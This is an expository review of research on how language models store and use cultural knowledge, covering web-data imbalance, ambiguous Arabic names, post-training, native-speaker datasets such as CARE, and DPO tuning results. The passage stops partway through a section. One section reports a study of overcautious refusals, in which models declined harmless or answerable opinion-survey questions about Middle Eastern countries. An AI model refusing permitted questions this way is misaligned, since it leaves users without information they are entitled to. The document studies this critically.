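A model can get a question about religion or local life wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but doesn't use it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second problem. When asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When the question specified Japan, it answered "green".

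Models can also fail because they lack the relevant knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a list of contract conditions that didn't match the one in an eleventh-century Hanafi manual. If the model never learned the manual's list, no rewording of the question would get the model to produce it.

Rephrasing the question is the simplest way to test whether a model lacks the knowledge. If the model then answers correctly, it had the knowledge, unless it guessed. Repeated failure suggests that the knowledge is missing but doesn't prove it, because another wording might have worked.

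Models sometimes lack the knowledge a question requires, and sometimes have it but don't use it. Missing knowledge probably explains most failures on little-documented places and books. Unused knowledge explains many of the wrong defaults, such as giving an American answer to a question in Japanese.

### Some places have little text

The web describes some places far more than others. Sahu and colleagues measured this in *The Culture Funnel* using a sample of CulturaX, a large public collection of web pages. They had a language model pick out the pages with cultural content and label each one with the place it was about.

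| Language of the pages | Places they most often describe |
|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73%, Turkey 3%, Eritrea 2% |
| Arabic | Egypt 19%, Saudi Arabia 11%, Morocco 6% |
| English | United States 18%, India 8%, United Kingdom 4% |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74%, Portugal 11%, United States 1% |
| Spanish | Spain 32%, Mexico 13%, Argentina 13% |

Spain has less than half of Mexico's population but more than twice its share of the Spanish-language pages. Egypt's lead over Morocco is roughly in line with population, but a model's knowledge depends on the total amount of text, not the amount per inhabitant. That fits with GPT-4.1 doing much better in Arabic on questions about Egypt than on questions about Morocco, though dialect probably played a part too.

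Only one of the 50 places that the sample describes most is in Africa, and only one is in South America. The sample also understates the gap in the amount of text between languages, because it contains 100,000 English pages and 10,000 in each other language, whereas English makes up a far larger share of the full web and Amharic a far smaller one. Places that few pages describe often also have languages with little written text, so a model has few pages to learn from and processes them less accurately.

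Adding languages to the sample increased the number of places covered but not the share of pages with cultural content. Translated pages may not even add places, since an American math problem translated into Swahili teaches a model nothing about Tanzania.

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested whether rarity causes errors. They gave models short social media passages that each mentioned something like a dish, a town or a person, and asked the models to pick out the name. Because companies don't publish their training data, they used a large web collection instead to count how often each name occurs. As expected, models did poorly on many Arab names that occurred fewer than ten times. They did best on names that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times.

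But rarity can't explain why accuracy dropped again for names that occurred more than a million times, or why it dropped more steeply in Arabic than in English.

### Common names can confuse a model

Many of the most frequent Arab names are also ordinary words. "Makloube", the name of a rice dish that the cook turns upside down to serve, also means "flipped" in Arabic. In one passage, a model found the dish in the English version but missed it in the Arabic one. When Naous and Xu replaced it with "lasagna", which has only one meaning, the model found it in both languages.

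The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, picked out the right name.

| Kind of name | Arabic text: Arab / Western names | English text: Arab / Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 81% / 96% | 99% / 100% |
| Women's first names | 63% / 77% | 100% / 99% |
| Sports clubs | 69% / 79% | 93% / 96% |
| Food | 84% / 85% | 96% / 98% |
| Religious places | 82% / 83% | 99% / 98% |
| Drinks | 83% / 78% | 99% / 98% |

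For frequent Arab place names with a single meaning, most models were right nearly 90% of the time. When the name was also an ordinary word, models barely reached 70%. Persian, Urdu and other languages that use Arabic script add to the ambiguity. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouezzane looks like the Persian word for "weight".

The way models split text into pieces makes this worse. A very common word usually becomes a single piece, so the dish and the adjective look identical to the model, and it can only use the surrounding words to tell them apart. Models scored lowest on names that formed a single piece. On these names, models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which turn more words into single pieces, did worse than models with medium-sized ones.

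This test measures whether a model recognizes a name, which is easier than knowing anything about what it refers to. The high English scores show that the Arab names themselves aren't the obstacle, but they don't show that the model knows more about Arab food in English, because English also marks names with capital letters, which Arabic doesn't have. More Arabic text of the same kind would give the model more examples of the dish's name, but also many more of the adjective.

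### Locals don't write everything down

Some knowledge is hard to find in text because everyone in the community already has it. Guo and colleagues checked this by searching Google for CARE's questions. For each question, they took the main text of each of the first ten pages, had GPT-4o score it out of 10 against the reference answer, and kept the best score. The table compares those scores with the share of questions that native speakers could answer immediately and with GPT-4o's own answers. Each cell gives the figures for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, in that order.

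| Category | Native speakers who knew | Best Google page | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 96% / 100% / 87% | 2.7 / 2.3 / 2.6 | 8.7 / 8.8 / 7.7 |
| Commonsense | 100% / 90% / 93% | 2.9 / 3.0 / 3.0 | 9.0 / 7.8 / 8.6 |
| Entities | 50% / 70% / 17% | 5.6 / 5.9 / 3.4 | 8.4 / 7.5 / 8.4 |
| Literacy | 56% / 20% / 23% | 6.5 / 7.2 / 3.0 | 8.1 / 7.4 / 8.3 |

For Chinese and Arab culture, the pages Google found scored much higher on proverbs and famous names than on the manners and habits that nearly every native speaker knew. This difference matters more than the low scores, because the pages weren't written to answer CARE's questions and could contain the right fact but still score badly. That handicap applies to every category, so it can't easily explain why pages about proverbs did so much better. The Japanese pages scored badly in every category, so they neither support the pattern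 nor count strongly against it.

GPT-4o did far better than the web pages, even on norms. It graded its own answers, but its lead of five or six points is too large to be explained by bias toward them. The training text can therefore contain a fact that no page explains. A model is trained on many stories, film scripts and forum posts in which Chinese people address their elders, and it can learn the rule from them even if none of them states it, whereas a search engine has to find a page that does.

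Smaller models benefit much less from such scattered hints. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.6 on Chinese norms and 3.9 on Chinese commonsense. Chinese, Arabic and Japanese all have a great deal of text, but in a language with few novels or forums online, the hints may be missing along with the explanations. This is probably the strongest case for asking native speakers, because they can supply what a model can't learn from the available text.

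### Does post-training crowd culture out?

A model that learned about a culture in pretraining may get little training data about it afterwards. Sahu and colleagues labeled data from each stage of training and found much less cultural content in the later stages. The last dataset in the table is used to train models to reason through a problem before answering.

| Dataset | Used for | Cultural content | Math |
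|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% | under 1% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12% | 42% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 18% | 4% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | under 1% | 89% |

The paper calls this a consistent decline, but the share rises from 12% to 18% between fine-tuning and preference tuning. The four datasets also come from separate projects, so they don't trace the training of any single model.

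Cohere's Command A, a language model, labeled each item's subject, task and place, and whether the item was cultural. It labeled whole documents in the pretraining set but only the user's prompts in the other sets, because the researchers assumed that cultural prompts would get cultural answers. A long web page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line prompt is, so this difference exaggerates the fall in cultural share. On the other hand, the researchers left much of the code out of the fine-tuning set before labeling it, which raised that set's cultural share.

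The label is also broad. It covers 95% of translation tasks, including a request to translate a scene about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. The model's labels agreed only weakly with the majority of human annotators in traditional Chinese (0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement) and moderately in Hindi (0.61).

Sahu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to subject matter, because developers fill post-training data with math, code and science. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the reason. If the fine-tuning set had the pretraining set's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each subject, about 26% of it would be cultural instead of 12%. By that calculation, the change of subjects accounts for 14 of the 53 points. If the pretraining set is instead given the fine-tuning set's mix, the change accounts for 30 points. Either way, a large part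 of the fall occurs within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share drops from 88% to 49%, though much of that could be because the researchers read only the prompts.

A fairer comparison is between sets of prompts. In conversations that users of AI models had shared, 24% of the prompts were cultural, twice the proportion in Dolci Instruct. In the Aya Dataset, which contributors from many countries wrote by hand, 68% were. Fine-tuning data can therefore contain plenty of cultural material if developers set out to collect it.

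None of this shows that models forget what they learned earlier, and Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much models forget. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested forgetting directly in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. A model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same average score as before, so they counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it.

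Some of those changes happen by chance, because a model can guess right the first time and wrong the second. For a multiple-choice test with *k* options, the expected share of questions that change this way is (1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*), where *b* is the accuracy before training and *a* the accuracy after it. With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, that is 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3%. If 10% of the answers went from right to wrong, the researchers would subtract that 3% and count 7% of the answers as forgotten.

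Training models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting overall, but much more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason produced large gains in math and logic and little forgetting in most subjects, but a lot in culture. Larger models generally forgot less. The models tested, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, are all well behind current ones.

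These results fit the idea that post-training on math and code makes a model lose some of its cultural knowledge. However, Harmon and colleagues warn that a "forgotten" fact may still be in the model but be harder to retrieve.

### Knowledge that stays unused

The pumpkin question is one of many on which a model gives a local answer only if the user names the place. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much naming the place changes the answers of seven models from 2024 or earlier. Each question had two options, such as a typical American name and a typical Russian one, and asked which was more likely "here". They asked it in English after the sentence "I live in Russia", and then in Russian without it. They did the same for Turkish, French and Bengali.

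Models usually chose the local option at least 10 percentage points more often when the prompt named the country than when it didn't. The largest gap was 68 points, for the small model Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 37 points for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 20 points for the version with 70 billion.

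Weak Bengali or Turkish could explain part of the gap, since one version was in English and the other wasn't, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. In another test, the researchers put a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, and the gap shrank dramatically. A single word can indicate which country the question is about without improving the model's Bengali.

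The questions were easy, though. To choose between "George" and "Sergey", a model only has to connect a name with a country, so the results don't show that it has deeper knowledge of Russian life that it isn't using. Some responses counted as failures were also sensible. When no country was stated, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. A person who writes in French may live in Senegal, so assuming they live in Paris could be wrong.

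Naming the country also made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues then compared Gemma 2 9B's internal activity with and without a stated country, and added the difference while the model answered prompts that named no country. Its answers became more local, and its stories stayed varied and became less stereotyped. The researchers had added no facts about any culture, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

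### Safety training and refusals

Post-training can also change which of its possible answers a model gives, or whether it answers at all. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared early open models before and after post-training. On 245 survey questions, Llama 2 7B initially matched American and Jordanian opinion about equally well (a difference of 0.3 points) and matched Nigerian opinion 2.5 points better than American. After post-training, it matched American opinion 4.5 points better than Jordanian and 3.5 points better than Nigerian. Its match with German and Australian opinion didn't change significantly relative to American opinion.

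Post-training also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers had meant to build English assistants. About 13% of one model's fine-tuning data was in other languages, which probably helped. Ryan and colleagues compared models that others had released and didn't change the training themselves, so they could show that opinions shifted during post-training but not which part caused the shift.

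In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue that models often contain fairly accurate information about what people in a country think but refuse to give it. They call this the "alignment veto". They asked 26 models 864 questions from two large opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions concern subjects that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance.

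Their score is 1 − |*m* − *h*|/*R*, where *m* is the model's answer, *h* is the average answer of people in the country, and *R* is the distance between the ends of the scale. If people's average answer is 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, a model that answers 3 scores 1 − 0.4/3, or 0.87, and a model that answers 1 scores 0.20.

A refusal contains no number to score, so the researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to "1", "2", "3" and "4" as it began to refuse, scaled them up to total 100%, and used them to calculate an average answer. If the scaled probabilities were 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the average would be 3.3, which scores 0.97.

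On the 29 sensitive questions, the answers models gave scored 0.690, lower than the 0.718 for the answers they withheld. Moderately sensitive questions showed no such difference. Fully post-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. Refusal rates also varied by country, and models refused questions about Palestine most often even though their answers about it were the most accurate.

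The difference between 0.690 and 0.718 is statistically significant but very small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The average difference vanished in a wider set of 222 sensitive questions chosen by language models, though the withheld answers still matched the spread of public opinion slightly better than the given ones. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the veto affects only the narrow range of subjects that safety training targets. That may be right, but the effect deserves some caution because it was found in only 29 questions and did not hold on average in the larger set.

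Refusals were also difficult to identify. A small language model labeled them, and when people checked 500 of the replies it had labeled as refusals, 27% contained an answer. These replies typically contained a statement that the answering model had no opinion, followed by a number. Excluding them made the difference between withheld and given answers slightly larger, so the labeling errors didn't cause that difference.

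The study has causal evidence for some claims but not others. The researchers strengthened and weakened the internal activity associated with refusing in Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals rose and fell with it. A second kind of intervention, in another small model, turned a refusal into an answer in 42 of 48 cases, though these covered only 8 of the 29 questions. These results are good evidence that refusing is a separate step that can block an answer the model would otherwise give.

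The evidence that safety training creates this step is weaker. OLMo 3 32B refused 9% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after preference tuning and 36% after a final stage of training, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose and then held steady. That pattern would be surprising if training were erasing knowledge. But each stage teaches the model many things at once, and the study didn't test whether a version trained without the safety examples would refuse less.

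Refusals also don't explain every failure. Of the 29 sensitive questions, models often refused 11 that they could answer fairly accurately. They answered 9 others readily but inaccurately, most of them about gender equality, and had little trouble with the remaining 9. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions barely more often than harmless ones, and it answered the sensitive ones more accurately than any other model in the study. The problem may already be smaller in the leading models, though the study didn't include any from late 2026.

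### Why the local language sometimes hurts

Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered the models' scores in the same study by 0.05 on average. Models trained specifically for Arabic lost accuracy too. Models also gave the same answer for all 14 Arab countries more often in Arabic (66.5% of the questions) than in English (46.5%). The surveys show real differences between these countries, so a Moroccan who asks in Arabic may get a general Arab answer.

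Zahraei and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models understood the cultures less well in these languages or just read the languages less well. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. It compares a model's results in the local language and in English, both on questions about the region and on questions that need no local knowledge. The difference on the general questions shows how well the model handles the language compared with English. Subtracting that from the difference on the regional questions leaves what the language adds to the model's access to local knowledge.

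On INCLUDE-2.0, Qwen 3 32B did better in English than in the original languages by 7.3 points on questions with the same answer everywhere, but by only 2.0 points on facts found mainly in local sources. The difference, 5.3 points, is a rough estimate of how much asking in the original languages helped on local facts, after allowing for the model's general weakness in those languages. It is rough because a point on an easy set of questions doesn't mean the same as a point on a hard one. *The Masked Advantage* deals with this by estimating each question's difficulty and each model's ability on a common scale.

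### What each cause implies for a remedy

Developers can start by repeating the questions a model got wrong, this time naming the country or the school of law. If that corrects the answer, the model already has the information and mainly needs training on when to use it. Preference pairs suit this well, because the model can already produce both the better and the worse answer. For example, if a Japanese speaker prefers an answer that describes a pumpkin as green to one that describes it as orange, training on that preference teaches the model to assume a green pumpkin when a question is in Japanese.

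If the answer stays wrong, the model probably lacks the fact. Preference tuning on a pair of answers that both omit it won't help, and Guo and colleagues found that such tuning did little for models that started out weak on a subject. The fact has to come from new pretraining text, example answers by people who know it, or a source the model can consult. For manners and daily habits, native speakers are the best source, since they know the answers and the web often doesn't state them. For a list of conditions in a law manual, the manual is a better source, since a native speaker would have to look it up too.

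To handle names with two meanings, developers need to change how models split up text or add training examples that show both meanings in context. If post-training weakens cultural knowledge, developers could include more cultural material at that stage. Selecting that material from ordinary training data may not be enough, since Sahu and colleagues barely improved a small model's cultural scores that way.

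Fixing needless refusals requires changing what post-training rewards. Native speakers can point out when a model has refused a harmless question about their country. But they can't settle by themselves which sensitive questions a model should answer, because people in the same country disagree about that.

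## How is native-speaker feedback collected and used in training?

Native speakers can write questions, write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, or rate models' answers for preference tuning. The questions determine which subjects the training covers.

### Who writes and who rates

The largest collection of hand-written examples is the *Aya Dataset*. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) let anyone fluent in a language contribute, and 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up. The dataset has 204,114 question-answer pairs in 65 languages, and *Aya Model* (2024) describes fine-tuning a multilingual model on about 199,500 of them. Half of the languages had 15 contributors or fewer. One person wrote all the Zulu pairs, and another wrote all the Sindhi pairs.

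*Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025) had stricter rules about who could take part. Forty-four trained native speakers wrote 17,411 Arabic pairs about all 22 Arab countries, and at least two people reviewed each pair. The team had local members for 15 countries, and people from neighboring countries wrote about the other seven, including Iraq and Somalia.

*CIDAR*, by Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues (2024), consists mostly of edited translations. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated 9,109 English pairs into Arabic, and about 12 reviewers corrected the language and replaced Western content, for example changing "John Smith" to "Ali Khalid". They changed 64.5% of the pairs. About 891 more pairs, on Arabic grammar, came from a website.

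For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings instead of example answers. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who chatted with 21 models about subjects of their choice and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers encouraged them to talk about values and controversial issues, and gave them no definition of a good answer. All the conversations were in English, so PRISM records what people from many countries think but not how models answer in their languages.

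The table compares these datasets with CARE, which combines all three kinds of contribution.

| Dataset | Questions | Example answers | Ratings of models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | Fluent speakers wrote or edited them | Fluent speakers wrote or edited them | None |
| CIDAR | Mostly translated, then edited | Mostly translated, then edited | None |
| Palm | Native speakers wrote them | Native speakers wrote them | None for training |
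| PRISM | Participants wrote them in English | None | 1 to 100 |
| CARE | Native speakers selected or wrote them | Native speakers wrote or revised them | 1 to 10 |

Newer projects collect preferences in other ways. For *IndoPref* (2025), fluent Indonesian speakers wrote the questions, and annotators compared pairs of answers. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers the 22 countries of the Arab League. Its annotators checked and refined draft preferences, which takes less work than writing them from scratch but may leave the subjects of the drafts unchanged. The project used different combinations of country and topic for training and testing, so a model can't do well on the test just by memorizing the training data.

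### How CARE got its questions

Guo and colleagues first looked for cultural questions in existing datasets. Native speakers went through parts of Aya by hand and removed general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has. They kept 1,324 of 4,909 Chinese questions (27%) and 600 of 3,264 Japanese ones (18%), but only 457 of 14,210 Arabic ones (3%). To find more Arabic questions, they filtered about 2,000 items from CIDAR in the same way and kept 162.

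Aya's contributors were fluent speakers, but most of what they wrote in these three languages was not about culture by this standard. Sahu and colleagues used a much broader definition and counted 68% of Aya's prompts as cultural.

The annotators also translated questions from four English-language collections of cultural knowledge and then wrote new ones. The table covers only the questions about the speakers' own cultures.

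| Source | Chinese | Arab | Japanese | Share about social norms or commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya and CIDAR | 575 | 440 | 412 | 3% |
| Four English collections | 60 | 61 | 50 | 79% |
| Newly written | 190 | 196 | 260 | 70% |

Aya and CIDAR supplied many questions about famous people, dishes and proverbs but almost none about manners or daily habits, which locals rarely write about. Guo and colleagues therefore used annotators who had lived abroad and seen their own customs from outside. The Chinese and Arab annotators were students at universities abroad, and the Japanese annotators were workers with university degrees.

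These annotators searched sites such as Reddit and the Chinese forum Zhihu for phrases like "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad" to get ideas for questions. This works well for customs that differ between countries, but less well for those that differ between regions or social classes within one country. A student who moves from Cairo to Atlanta will mostly notice customs that are common across America, rather than those specific to Atlanta or to one social class.

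They also rewrote vague questions and thin answers. For example, the guidelines replace a question about Chinese "customs about footwear" with one about whether people wear outdoor shoes at home. Another question, about the color of a Chinese bride's dress, originally had the answer "Red." The revised answer adds that red is usual at traditional weddings, that brides also choose other colors, and that many wear both a red dress and a white one.

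The finished dataset has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 responses. More than a third of the questions (1,245) are written in Chinese, Arabic or Japanese but are about other cultures, such as those of the United States and Germany.

### How people rated the answers

CARE collected answers to its questions from nine models. Five were large for 2024 (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B), and four were smaller models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Native speakers ranked the answers to each question, then scored them from 1 to 10.

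Raters for CARE were instructed to rely on the reference answer, to score any answer containing wrong information below 6, and to score error-free answers higher if they had more useful details. A rating therefore combines a native speaker's impression with a fact check against the reference answer. This helps with proverbs and famous names, which many of the raters didn't know without help, but a mistake in the reference answer can carry over into the ratings.

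| | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prepared the questions and rated the answers | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Additional raters | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Questions in that language | 1,718 | 862 | 910 |
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The two Chinese annotators had to rate more than 15,000 answers between them. To check consistency, each additional rater scored the answers to 75 randomly chosen questions. Agreement was high, but everyone used the same reference answers and the same rules about errors and detail, which would bring their scores closer together. The Arab agreement figure also depends on a single additional rater. High agreement shows that the raters applied the instructions consistently, but it doesn't show whether so few people can speak for a culture.

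### From nine ratings to one pair

Suppose the nine answers to a question about addressing elders score 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. CARE pairs the 9 with the 2 and leaves out the other seven. Training uses only which answer in the pair scored higher, so a 9 paired with a 2 is treated the same as a 7 paired with a 6.

Raters sometimes disagree about which of two similar answers is better, but they are unlikely to reverse the best and the worst, which is an advantage of using the two extremes. But the worst answer may be bad for reasons unrelated to culture. In CARE's test, Mistral 7B averaged 2.1 out of 10 on Arab questions, while GPT-4o averaged 8.1. Many pairs probably contrast a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and so teach general answer quality along with culture.

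Guo and colleagues trained a separate version of each model for each language, using one pair of answers for each question outside their test sets. They had 1,513 questions for Chinese, 757 for Japanese and 644 for Arabic. The ratings can supply more training data, because nine answers to a question could form up to 36 pairs. Zhang and colleagues derived 11,865 training examples from CARE for their reward models.

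### How DPO learns from a pair

Preference tuning originally required a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to do without one.

They began with a standard assumption about preferences: the larger the difference between two answers' rewards, the more likely people are to choose the answer with the higher one. They also assumed that developers want a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with. The best such model has an exact formula:

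π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to question x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model. The reward is r(x, y), and β controls how strongly training keeps the tuned model close to the starting model. Z(x) is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Rearranging the formula gives the reward as β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Both answers in a pair have the same question and therefore the same Z(x), which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains depends only on the two models' probabilities, which developers can calculate. The DPO loss for one pair is:

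Loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The question |
| y⁺ and y⁻ | The better-rated and the worse-rated answer |
| π | The model in training |
| π₀ | The reference model, a frozen copy from before training |
| log | The natural logarithm |
| β | The strength of the pull towards the reference model (0.1 in the CARE experiments) |
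| σ | The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 |

Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss constrains how far the model drifts from the reference model by comparing the two.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the better answer's log-ratio is +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the worse answer's is −3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The difference of 5, multiplied by a β of 0.1, is 0.5, so the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622, or 0.474. The model's probabilities now imply a 62% chance that a person would prefer the better answer, up from 50%.

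The next table adds two other outcomes. The last column shows how strongly the pair affects the next update, leaving aside β.

| Outcome | Log-ratio of better answer | Log-ratio of worse answer | Loss | Weight in next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Better answer more likely, worse less likely | +2 | −3 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Both answers less likely | −2 | −7 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
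| Worse answer more likely, better less likely | −3 | +2 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

Training gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause a model's output to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. For the same gap, the loss is 0.474 whether the preferred answer has become 7.4 times as likely or only about a seventh as likely. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model gives the preferred answer more often.

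### What this can and cannot teach

The formula for the ideal tuned model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. For example, a model asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is might answer "orange" 90% of the time and "green", the correct answer, 10%. If the reward for "green" is higher by 0.3 and β is 0.1, "green" becomes about 20 times as likely relative to "orange", and its share rises to 69%. But if the model had answered "green" only once in a million tries, the same reward would raise its share to about 20 in a million.

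DPO therefore works best for choosing among answers that a model can already produce, although a large enough reward could raise any nonzero probability. Some of CARE's better-rated answers probably contain facts that a smaller model lacks, and training on them makes those exact words more likely. But the two answers in a pair also differ in length, tone and detail, and the pair doesn't show whether people preferred one because of the fact.

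Example answers teach facts more directly, but still slowly. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the code numbers of 800 medical terms, each phrased in five ways. The model knew 2.8% of the codes before training and had learned 71.9% after 20 passes through the data. On average, it needed 2.9 passes to learn a code it had produced at least once in 50 tries before training, and 11.4 to learn any other code. The CARE experiments, by comparison, used three passes.

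A model may well learn where a rice wine comes from more quickly than it learns code numbers, because code numbers are arbitrary. But learning one fact rarely helps a model with another. In a related test, training on half of a set of biological terms corrected only 5.8% of the model's wrong answers about the other half. A few thousand pairs could therefore cover at most a small part of what people know about a region. They are better suited to teaching a habit that can apply to many questions, such as assuming that a question in Japanese is about Japan.

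Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. It learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. When they left out the new facts, there was no such fall.

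The damage came mainly from names that resembled existing ones. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, the model started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random codes in place of city names did almost no harm. Training on unfamiliar towns and dishes could therefore make a model less reliable about familiar ones. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself, much as DPO does. The model still learned nearly as many new facts.

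Developers can also avoid the problem by not using fine-tuning to teach facts. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers redesigned its fine-tuning data with research on unfamiliar facts in mind. They chose to leave facts to lookup tools and passages supplied to the model, so when asked who currently holds a public office, the model looks up the answer.

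## What changed when models were trained on native-speaker feedback?

Preference tuning on native speakers' ratings improved small models' answers about culture, usually by less than half a point out of 10. Extra training on Japanese text improved the same models' answers about Japan by one to three points. Most of the trials used models from 2024 or earlier with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Trials on scripture or religious law are hard to find.

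### Scores before and after CARE

Guo and colleagues tuned four models with DPO, making a separate version of each for Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They then asked 150 new questions about each culture in its own language. GPT-4o graded the answers out of 10 against human reference answers.

| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
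| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve scores rose, by 0.38 points on average. With 150 questions per culture, several of the smaller rises could easily be luck, but it would be surprising for all twelve scores to rise if the tuning had no effect. The largest rise was Llama's 1.10 points on Chinese culture. This closed about a fifth of its gap with GPT-4o, which scored 8.73 on the same questions without tuning.

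The gains varied by type of question. The next table averages them over the twelve combinations of model and culture.

| Category | Average gain | Scores that fell, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.6 | 2 |
| Opinions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Social norms | 0.4 | 0 |
| Entities | 0.3 | 3 |
| Literacy | 0.2 | 3 |

Feedback helped most with everyday habits and open-ended questions, and least with famous names and proverbs. We would expect this pattern if preference pairs mainly teach a model to choose better among answers it can already give. The pattern is also discouraging for religion, since questions about verses and rulings most resemble those about names and proverbs.

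### Do stronger models gain more?

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning strengthens models that already have knowledge of a culture and does little for those that lack it. Mistral's results support this. The model started with low scores, gained almost nothing on Chinese and Japanese culture, and got worse on Chinese entities and literacy.

Llama doesn't fit this pattern. On Chinese culture, it started slightly above Mistral (3.78 against 3.53) but gained about 14 times as much. On Chinese entities, Llama started at 3.14 and Mistral at 3.03, yet Llama gained 0.72 points and Mistral lost 0.60. Qwen had less room to improve than Llama, but that doesn't explain its smaller gain on Chinese culture, because Llama covered 18% of the distance to a perfect score and Qwen covered 12%.

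Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between starting score and gain is only about 0.1. It rises to about 0.6 without Llama, the model that gained most, so the conclusion fits the other three models fairly well but fails for Llama. Four models are too few to settle whether the conclusion holds in general.

Guo and colleagues also tuned several sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) on the Chinese pairs. Every size improved, and training on more pairs generally helped more. Training on just a quarter of the pairs raised one score by 74%, and this small amount of data helped the smaller models most. This is also evidence against the idea that weak models gain little.

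A model's starting score may be the wrong thing to look at, because it doesn't show whether the model lacks the facts or just doesn't use them. Llama may have had more information about China than its answers showed. But Mistral evidently also had some knowledge that tuning failed to bring out, because it scored 4.37 on Chinese culture when the researchers asked it to think step by step and only 3.61 after tuning.

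### How much of the gain was about culture?

Tuning on CARE could also have taught the models to write better answers on any subject. To check this, Guo and colleagues tuned the same models on three general preference datasets. Two of them, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, were machine-translated from English, and their preferences didn't come from people. For the third, HelpSteer3, human raters had judged answers in Chinese and Japanese.

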